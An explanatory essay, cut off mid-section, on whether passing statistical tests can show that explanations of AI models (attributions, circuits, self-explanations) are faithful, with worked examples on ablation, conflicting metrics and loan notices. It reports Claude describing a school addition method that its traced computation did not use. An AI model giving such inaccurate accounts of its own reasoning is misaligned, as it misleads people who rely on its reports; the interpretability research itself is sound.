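# Whether passing a statistical test can verify that an explanation is faithful to a model

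## Explanations, faithfulness and hypothesis tests

An explanation of an AI model is a statement about how the model produces its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules that a neural network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. An engineer who reads the weights learns almost nothing about why a given input led to a given output. Researchers in explainable AI try to find out why. In one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, they try to reverse engineer the algorithm that the network's internal parts carry out.

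Explanations can be wrong. A faithful explanation describes what the model does and why, whether or not it sounds convincing. Faithfulness is hard to check because researchers usually don't know how the model reached its output, which is why they need an explanation. They have therefore proposed many indirect checks. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviews 362 papers that introduced measures of explanation quality, with faithfulness the most common target. Fifteen of those papers used statistical significance tests to show that an explanation differs from a random or naive one.

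### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a table column, a pixel or a word, a number for how much it mattered to the output. If a model classifies a film review as negative, an attribution might give "dull" a high score and "the" a score near zero. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares attributions to familiar summaries such as the mean. An attribution reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers, much as a mean reduces a large dataset to one number. The paper argues that anyone can compute such a summary, but showing that it is faithful requires separate evidence.

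A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers say carries out a given task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a graph, in which each node is an operation and each edge passes the output of one operation to the next. In this graph, a circuit is a set of edges that connects the input to the output.

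*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually clean circuit. It comes from small models trained on Python code with almost all the weights forced to zero, so that each part of the network had few connections. The circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information from one position to another) uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. Circuits were roughly 16 times larger in a model with equal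 predictive ability that was trained without the constraint.

Explanations in words may come from a researcher, a second model, or the model itself. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a simple example of the last kind. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

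### Ablation

The most common way to check an explanation against a model is ablation, which means replacing part of an input, or part of the model's internal activity, with another value to see what changes. With an attribution, a researcher can delete the highest-scoring words and run the model again. The prediction should change if those words drove it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores this test as 1 if removing the top *k* parts of the input changes the prediction and 0 if it does not, then averages the scores over different values of *k*. The complementary check keeps only the top-scoring words, and the prediction should then stay the same.

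Deleting part of a network is less straightforward, because later operations still need a value from it. Zero ablation replaces that value with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the part's average over a large body of text. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation on every node outside a circuit and found that the model still performed the task, which is evidence that the circuit is sufficient. Performance collapsed when they mean-ablated only the circuit's few nodes, which is evidence that the circuit is also necessary.

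The replacement can also come from a run of the same model on a slightly different input. Shi and colleagues use the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a competent model should complete with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 removes that constraint, so the values recorded on the altered prompt are ones the model produces on ordinary text, but they lack the relevant information. Researchers can also choose a replacement to steer the model toward a specific output. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, swapped its internal representation of Texas for that of California, and found that the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. All these procedures are ablations in the broad sense, but they can give different results, so an ablation result means little unless the reader knows what replaced the missing part.

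### Faithfulness and plausibility

Claude's account of its addition was plausible, but the available evidence suggests it was unfaithful. When Anthropic's researchers traced the computation, they found no sign of the school method Claude described. One path through the network approximated the sum while a parallel path computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Anthropic cautions that its tracing tools capture only a fraction of the computation and can introduce artefacts.

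*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness central to the field. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce plausible ones, but that training doesn't tie them to the model they are supposed to describe. Jacovi and Goldberg were worried about how people would use such explanations. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful reason, may be worse off than a judge who sees no reason.

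They also argued that neither human approval nor better human performance can serve as evidence of faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

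More recent work on language models supports part of this concern. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's explanation of itself persuasive even when its answer was incorrect. Those explanations may still have been faithful, since an explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, finds that observers who have read a model's explanation predict its answers to closely related questions better than observers who have not. The objection about highlighted punctuation does not apply to this test, because observers are scored on predicting the model's answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

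Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg infer that the two will always differ on some inputs. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked the field to work out when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, likewise define faithfulness as a matter of degree, and show that common measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

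### How a hypothesis test works

A method for finding circuits may produce one that reproduces a model's outputs well, but it might find an equally good-looking circuit in any network, including one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a hypothesis test for this possibility, and the example illustrates all the parts of such a test.

The null hypothesis is the statement that the test assumes true and tries to reject with data. Here it is that the explanation arises from random computation. The test statistic is a single number computed from the data, in this case a score for how well the circuit does. To learn what scores to expect under the null hypothesis, the researcher randomises the network's weights, applies the same method to the scrambled network, records the score, and repeats this *B* times. The p-value is then

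$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of scrambled networks that score at least as high as the real one})}{B + 1}$$

If 2 out of 100 scrambled networks match or beat the real one, the p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were correct. Because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is not the probability that it is true.

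Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a significance level, usually 0.05 by convention. If the p-value is at or below that level, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis, and otherwise retains it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and retaining a false one is a Type II error. The significance level caps how often Type I errors happen over many uses of the test. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a specified alternative is true, so a test with 90% power fails to reject the null hypothesis 10% of the time when that alternative is true.

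Nothing automatically limits the Type II error rate. Suppose the circuit is genuine but the researcher scrambles only 10 networks. The smallest p-value the formula can produce is 1/11, about 0.09. At the 0.05 level, the test therefore retains the null hypothesis whatever the data look like, so its power is zero.

### What rejecting and retaining each license

Rejecting the null hypothesis supports a limited conclusion. The data would be surprising if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions all held, so there is reason to doubt at least one of them. In the circuit example, if the test was run properly, the researcher can say that the circuit scores better than expected from random computation. That is useful to know, but the circuit can still omit much of what the model does. A small p-value also does not indicate a large effect. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing for the American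 Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, note that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough.

Retaining the null hypothesis supports even less of a conclusion, because it means only that there was not enough evidence to reject it. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials of the same treatment, both with a difference of exactly 3 between the treated and untreated groups. In one trial the standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision, is 2, and the p-value is 0.13. In the other it is 1, and the p-value is 0.003. A researcher who read the first result as "no effect" and the second as "an effect" would wrongly report that the trials conflict, even though their estimates are identical. Results that each retain the null hypothesis can also lead to its rejection when combined. For example, five studies with p-values of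 0.10 each fall short of significance, but a standard formula for combining them gives a p-value of 0.01.

People often misread the results of statistical tests. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret statistical results in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. In one set of studies, 39% of Australian university students took a nonsignificant result to mean there was no effect, compared with 13% when they saw the results as confidence intervals, which show the range of effect sizes compatible with the data.

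### A loan model and its explanation

US lenders who refuse a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision, even when a machine learning model makes it. For example, a consultant might explain a lender's model by saying that it refuses an application exactly when the applicant's debt exceeds 40% of income.

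The explanation is plausible, since a cautious loan officer might use the same rule, and it is nearly right. The model does refuse everyone whose debt is above the line, but it also refuses applicants from one postcode whose debt is well below it, for a reason the explanation omits. These refusals are the only cases where the explanation and the model disagree, and they make up 1 in 500 of this lender's applicants.

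An auditor who doesn't know about the postcode draws a sample of applications and compares the model's decision on each with the one the 40% rule would give. The auditor finds no statistically significant disagreement and reports that the explanation passed.

The auditor has failed to refute the explanation but has not verified it, because the explanation is false. Verifying a claim means establishing, to a stated standard, that it is true, whereas the auditor only looked for evidence against the explanation and did not find enough. How strongly this supports the explanation depends on how likely the search was to expose the fault (its severity).

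Jacovi and Goldberg point to the same asymmetry in tests that check whether similar decisions receive similar explanations. One suitable counterexample can disprove faithfulness, whereas proving it would require checking a very large number of cases or even the entire input space. In the consultant's explanation, one low-debt applicant from the postcode is enough to show that the word "exactly" is wrong, but no number of applicants from elsewhere would show this.

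Whether an explanation counts as faithful depends as much on the stated standard as on the search. The explanation is unfaithful if the lender needs a rule without exceptions, but faithful enough if the lender decided beforehand to accept disagreement on up to 1 applicant in 100, at least by a count that treats all disagreements alike. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few published measures of explanation quality come with a clear threshold for what counts as good, so users usually have to choose their own.

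## What an explanation claims and what a test of it measures

The consultant's 40% rule is easy to test because it implies a decision for every possible applicant. Most explanations are less definite. Suppose the consultant had instead supplied an attribution that scores debt at 0.7 and income at 0.2. The lender could take it to mean that a change in debt would move the decision more than a change in income, that the debt figure alone is enough to cause the refusal, or that the model's internal calculation puts more weight on debt. Some of these readings can be true while others are false, so someone has to choose one before the auditor can verify the explanation.

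A test can confirm or refute the claim that an explanation is faithful only after a researcher has made that claim specific. The researcher has to decide whether the claim concerns the model's behaviour or its inner mechanism, which comparisons bear on it, how to score each comparison and combine the scores, and how much error to tolerate. The tolerable error depends on what the explanation is for.

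### Behaviour or mechanism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two properties that are often called faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness means that their steps match as well. If a researcher runs the explanation as an algorithm, its intermediate values at each layer should be close to the model's for inputs from a stated distribution.

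An explanation can predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. Claude, for example, said it added 36 and 59 by the school method. That method predicts Claude's answer to every sum Claude gets right, so a tester who looked only at the answers would find no fault with the explanation, even though it misdescribes the steps Claude took.

Researchers disagree about whether tests of outputs count as tests of faithfulness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that they check only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's explanation fits with its other outputs. An explanation could do so without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing a word in the input changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context. The tester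 can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence.

The reply is correct but limited, because many different mechanisms can make an output depend on the same inputs. Changing the inputs can show that Claude's answer depends on both 36 and 59, but not whether anything inside the model carried a 1.

A researcher who looks inside the model still needs to make a definite claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues want every interpretability paper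 to state its estimand (the exact quantity that would answer its question), the interventions its claim covers, and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish.

### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin and colleagues put the choice of comparisons, scoring and combination into one formula. It covers explanations of a single output, in the form of either an attribution or a rationale, which is a set of input features marked as important without individual scores. Let $x$ be the input, $e$ the explanation, and $s(x)$ a number for how strongly the model supports the output in question, such as the probability of the class it predicted. Then

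$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\left[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\right]$$

The comparison distribution $\nu$ is a rule for drawing comparisons $\omega$, each of which pairs the original input with an altered input $x'$. The assessment rule $\ell$ gives each comparison a mark based on $s(x)$ and $s(x')$, usually a number that is higher when the model's response supports the explanation. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the marks into one number, usually by averaging. These three choices form a specification, $\Sigma$. The formula is called a functional because it takes a function, the model's score, and returns a number.

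Some conditions keep the parts separate. For example, the comparison distribution must not select comparisons based on the model's responses, so a tester can't keep only the ones on which the explanation did well.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The measures fall into three groups. Some, such as infidelity, test whether an attribution predicts changes in the model's score. Others, such as comprehensiveness, test whether disturbing the important features changes the score. The rest, such as sufficiency, test whether the score stays about the same when only the important features remain or when the other features change.

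Infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu_I}\Big[\big(\Delta_I - \textstyle\sum_j \phi_j I_j\big)^2\Big], \qquad \Delta_I = s(x) - s(x - I)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores, one for each feature $j$, and $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The sum of each feature's change times its attribution score is the predicted fall in the model's score, and $\Delta_I$ is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better.

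The result depends heavily on $\mu_I$, the distribution of changes. For a model with one input and the score $s(x) = x^2$, the best attribution at $x = 3$ is 6, the slope of the curve at that point, if the tester makes tiny changes. If the tester instead sets the input to zero, the score falls by 9 over a change of 3, so the best attribution is 3. Both are correct, each for its own kind of change. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that changing only $\mu_I$ can make each of three well-known attribution methods optimal: gradients, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and Shapley values (which share out the credit for joint effects).

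Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text. For a rationale $R$,

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}) \qquad\qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only the words in the rationale and $x^{\setminus R}$ deletes them. A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the model's confidence survives on those words alone. It has high comprehensiveness, because confidence drops without them.

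### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

These two measures can conflict. For example, a small model outputs yes if features A and B are both present, or if C and D are both present, and no otherwise. On an input with all four features, the output is yes. The score is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the explanations to compare are {A, B} and {A, C}.

For {A, B}, keeping only A and B still gives yes, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible value. Deleting A and B leaves C and D, which also give yes, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst value possible here.

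Keeping only {A, C} completes neither pair, so the output is no and sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible score. Deleting {A, C} leaves {B, D}, which also completes neither pair, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 0 = 1, the best possible score.

| Explanation | Output with only these features | Sufficiency (low is good) | Output without these features | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
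| {A, B} | yes | 0 (best) | yes | 0 (worst) |
| {A, C} | no | 1 (worst) | no | 1 (best) |

A and B together are enough for a yes, and removing A and C together is enough to prevent one. Both statements are true, with no noise or measurement error involved, but a bare list of features doesn't show which one its author meant. The list {A, B, C, D} would score perfectly on both measures only because it includes every feature.

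Infidelity gives different answers again, and they depend on how many features the tester deletes at once. If the tester deletes one feature at a time, the output never changes, so the best attribution gives all four features zero. If the tester deletes random pairs, the output changes for four of the six possible pairs, and the best attribution gives each feature 1/3.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict. The model's score in their example never falls when a feature is added, so the conflict doesn't depend on odd behaviour by the model. Of three attributions, the one with zero infidelity did worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and those two measures ranked the other two attributions in opposite orders.

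With trained models, too, the ranking of attributions can depend on the measure. DeYoung and colleagues compared attributions based on gradients with attributions based on attention weights, which are numbers a model uses to combine information from different words. On five of their seven datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency, although the sufficiency gaps were small (0.015 or less). Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, ranked four attributions of the same prediction for one line of a film review. The attribution from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input, came last on sufficiency but first on a measure that counts how many of the top-ranked words a tester must delete before the prediction flips.

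### Circuits

Tests of circuits involve the same choices. A common example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, an early language model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name, Mary. Testers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remains. The researchers who found the circuit reported that 87% remained.

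In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices involved in calculating a faithfulness score, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what values to replace them with, and which positions in the sentence to ablate. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the method they considered the best match to the original hypothesis.

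Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging each one's preferences and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues also found that dividing first gave a higher score.

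They also found that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. They studied a tiny, hand-built model that computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is identical for every input. The connection is therefore part of the circuit if ablation replaces its value with zero, which destroys the information, but not if ablation uses the value from another input, which changes nothing. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true answer, and three automatic methods had failed to recover it fully. Suitably adapted versions of those methods recovered the other circuit perfectly.

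*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, responded to this kind of ambiguity by splitting circuit faithfulness into two metrics. One gives higher scores to circuits that make the model perform well on the task, and the other to circuits that match the full model, including the parts that make it perform worse. A circuit that recovers 120% of the model's preference for the right answer therefore scores better on the performance metric, but worse on the matching metric, than one that recovers exactly 100%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends choosing the metric by purpose. The matching metric suits a researcher who wants to explain the model's whole algorithm, whether or not the behaviour is desirable.

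### Reasons for refusing a loan

An explanation's purpose can narrow the choice, as in US lending law. Lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule in April 2026 that ends its use of statistical tests for unintended discrimination under the act that requires these notices. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the notices in place.

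The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For instance, the lender may list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons.

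Shanklin and colleagues examined a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The method compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history and debt. To find each factor's share, it switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, repeats this in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the score across the orders. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

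They argue that the legal setting justifies choosing a reference profile close to the standard for approval. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. One of the commentary's examples compares the applicant with people whose total scores were at or just above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its published illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

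The commentary allows more methods than this argument implies, because its other example compares the applicant with all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for credit history and 12 for debt. People who barely passed average 15 for credit history and 20 for debt, so compared with them the applicant falls further short on debt. All applicants average 25 and 22, so compared with them the applicant falls further short on credit history. The two methods are both lawful but put different reasons first.

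The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

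Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would be ranked as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle how to treat interactions, and they leave the choice of assessment and aggregation rules to future work.

### Whether one measure is simply right

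A sceptic could accept all these conflicts and still hold that one measure is correct, just as a room has one temperature even when thermometers disagree. On this view, researchers should find the best measure and discard the others.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness, unlike thermometers, do not all measure one quantity. Their reconstructions reproduce each measure's rankings exactly, and the measures still differ, so the disagreement comes from what the measures define and not from how well anyone computes them. They add an argument that doesn't depend on the reconstructions. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A rationale can mean that the output depends on certain features or that those features are enough to produce it, and the explanation's use has to determine which is meant because the general idea of faithfulness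 does not.

Better testing of the measures wouldn't settle the matter either. Chan and colleagues checked how often each measure gave a better result for an attribution from a recognised method than for random scores. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both did so about three times in four. That is a reason to choose them over measures that did much worse, but not to choose one over the other. In the model with features A to D, both work perfectly but still give conflicting results.

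The reply is weaker against someone who thinks faithfulness is about mechanism. Under the functional, an assessment can use the model only through its output scores, so every measure that fits it shares a behavioural standard. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that a rival conception could require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and they limit their conclusion to measures for attributions and rationales. But a mechanistic standard would need a specification too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, for example, does not specify which inputs to use or how close the intermediate values must be.

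A pass therefore applies only to the specification used in the test. The auditor who checked the 40% rule compared its decisions with the model's on a sample of the lender's ordinary applicants, marked each pair as a match or a mismatch, and treated all mismatches alike. Under that specification, the fault affects 1 applicant in 500. If the auditor had calculated the disagreement separately for each postcode and reported the highest figure, the same rule would have looked much less faithful to the same model. If the lender had wanted to know how the model computes its decisions, it would have learned very little from whether the decisions matched.

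## Two opposite results that are both called passing

The auditor who checked the 40% rule reported a pass because a sample of applications showed no statistically significant disagreement between the rule and the lender's model. A second auditor could report a pass for a different reason. Suppose this auditor creates 100 rules that each refuse as many applicants as the model does but choose them at random. The 40% rule matches the model's decisions more often than any of the random rules do, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that the 40% rule does no better than chance.

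The first auditor passed the rule because the test failed to reject the null hypothesis that the rule agrees with the model, and the second passed it because the test rejected the null hypothesis that the rule does no better than chance. Both auditors tested correctly, but the rule is still false. A worse rule, such as refusing everyone whose debt exceeds 45% of income, would also beat the lotteries and, in a small enough sample, show no significant disagreement with the model. Someone who hears only that an explanation passed cannot tell whether the testers found evidence for the modest claim that it beats chance or failed to find evidence against the more ambitious claim that it agrees with the model.

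### Five tests of six circuits

Shi and colleagues used both meanings of passing in one paper. They began with three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs the task as well as the full model, the model cannot do the task without it, and it contains no unnecessary edges. They turned these into three demanding tests, which they call idealised, and added two tests that are more flexible and compare the circuit with random circuits.

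Researchers applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. Two come from GPT-2. The indirect object circuit picks the right name, and the greater-than circuit completes a span of years with a later end date. Two more come from very small language models. The induction circuit continues a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The last two come from models whose weights were compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits are known. One of these models reverses a sequence, and the other tracks the share of x's in a string.

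| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often | Retain it | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | Retain it | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Every edge in the circuit matters | Retain it | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstring |
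| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Reject it | All four circuits from trained models |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Reject it | All four, or all but docstring, depending on the random circuits |

The two meanings are easy to confuse. According to the caption on the paper's summary of the idealised tests, a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected. But the independence test has ticks beside p-values of 0.669 and 1.000, and in the appendix, retaining the null hypothesis counts as passing. A reader who trusted the caption would wrongly conclude that the induction circuit failed the independence test. Two versions of the paper carry the same caption.

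### Beating random circuits

For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by tracing random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had a set number of edges. They ran every circuit on the task and averaged the squared difference between its score and the full model's across prompts. The test statistic is the number of random circuits whose average is larger than the candidate's.

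They drew 100 random circuits and set the significance level at 0.05. To reject the null hypothesis, the candidate needs more wins than a circuit that beats 90% of random circuits would plausibly get. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the number of wins $W$ in 100 comparisons follows a binomial distribution, and

$$P(W \ge 95) \approx 0.058 \qquad\qquad P(W \ge 96) \approx 0.024$$

Ninety-five wins are therefore not quite enough, and the candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100.

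Larger random circuits are harder to beat because they are more likely to include the edges that matter. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the indirect object and greater-than circuits beat even those containing 90%. A random circuit that large can still fail because it lacks a single important edge. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given set of 30 edges only about 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues reason that if a circuit really produces the behavior, random circuits should match it about as often as they contain it, and their curves roughly fit that pattern.

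These results are good evidence that the four circuits are not arbitrary pieces of the network. They do not show how close any of them is to the model, because the test uses only the circuits' ranking. Suppose that on every prompt a model prefers the right name by 3, every random circuit prefers the wrong name by 2, and the candidate prefers the wrong name by 1. The candidate ranks above all 100 random circuits but still gives the wrong name on every prompt.

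The partial necessity test reverses the procedure. Shi and colleagues ablated the candidate circuit, measured how far the rest of the network departed from the full model, and compared this with the effect of ablating random circuits of the same size. Ablating each of the four circuits did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include any edge in the model, this was no longer true of the docstring circuit.

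For the indirect object and greater-than circuits, ablating the entire network had less effect than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

The indirect object and greater-than circuits also failed all three idealised tests. A paper could truthfully describe these circuits as passing or failing, depending on which tests it reported.

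### Retaining a null hypothesis of equivalence

For the equivalence test, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the model's score on a random input. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

The null hypothesis is that the circuit outperforms the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The circuits from trained models all fell well below this range. The indirect object circuit outperformed its model on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. Rejecting the null hypothesis was informative here because it showed that the circuits usually do the task worse than the full models.

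A pass would have been much less informative. The test counts how often the circuit wins, not by how much, so large errors can cancel out. In the examples below, the model scores the right name 3 higher than the wrong one on every prompt.

| Circuit's preference for the right name | Prompts on which it outperforms the model | Result with enough prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 on half the prompts, −7 on the other half | 50% | Passes |
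| 2.999 on every prompt | 0% | Fails |
| 3 on every prompt, an exact copy | 0% | Fails |

The circuit that passes gives the wrong name half the time. The circuit that is off by 0.001 fails because it is always slightly worse, and an exact copy fails because ties don't count as wins.

The last case arose in practice. Shi and colleagues explain that the test cannot be applied to the compiled circuits, which perform identically to their models by design. They describe the null hypothesis as true for these circuits, but it is false by the formula above. The two ticks for equivalence therefore reflect how the circuits were made, not the outcome of a test.

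Small samples make the test even easier to pass. With 40 inputs, it retains the null hypothesis for any circuit that outperforms the model on 11 to 29 of them, so a circuit that did worse than the model on 29 inputs would pass as equivalent.

### Retaining a null hypothesis of independence

The independence test is based on the idea that if a circuit alone is responsible for a task, ablating it should leave the network with no relevant information, so the ablated network's scores should not rise and fall with the full model's. Shi and colleagues measured this relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which covers nonlinear as well as linear dependence and is larger when the dependence is stronger. To get a p-value, they shuffled the full model's scores, so that each was paired at random with a score from the ablated network, and counted how often the shuffled data showed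 more dependence than the real data.

| Circuit | Reported dependence | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.000 | 0.000 | Fails |
| Indirect object | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fails |
| Docstring | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fails |
| Induction | 0.001 | 0.669 | Passes |
| Both compiled circuits | 0.000 | 1.000 | Passes |

The induction circuit was the only one from a trained model to pass, but two circuits that failed had the same reported dependence. The greater-than circuit had a lower reported dependence and failed most clearly.

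Low power could explain this pattern. The induction circuit may have passed because its data consist of only 40 sequences, too few to detect the dependence. For comparison, an ordinary correlation test on 40 pairs of scores would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about three times in four.

The published numbers are not enough to tell whether the induction circuit is really closer to independence than the others, as Shi and colleagues suggest when they call it the best aligned with their ideal, or whether the test lacked the power to detect its dependence. The numbers are rounded to three decimal places, so a reported 0.001 could be 0.0006 for one circuit and 0.0014 for another, more than twice as much. The criterion also depends on a bandwidth, which sets how close two scores must be to count as similar, and the tasks use different kinds of score. The induction task uses the log probability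 of the correct word, for example, while the greater-than task uses a difference between probabilities, so the same value may not mean the same strength of dependence in both. A power calculation would have helped to distinguish the two possibilities, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study Type II error for the equivalence and independence tests.

Even with a very large sample, the null hypothesis can be true when the claim is false. Suppose that after the circuit is ablated, the network still scores the right name exactly 3 higher than the wrong one on every prompt. It does the task perfectly without the circuit. But a constant score is statistically independent of everything, so the null hypothesis is true and the circuit passes. The same can happen if the full model's score is constant. For example, a compiled model that answers every input correctly has a constant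 score, so any circuit would pass.

Removing everything relevant to the task makes the scores independent, but the scores can also be independent when something relevant remains. A failure is therefore useful evidence of a flaw in the circuit, while a pass has several possible causes.

### Retaining a null hypothesis of minimality

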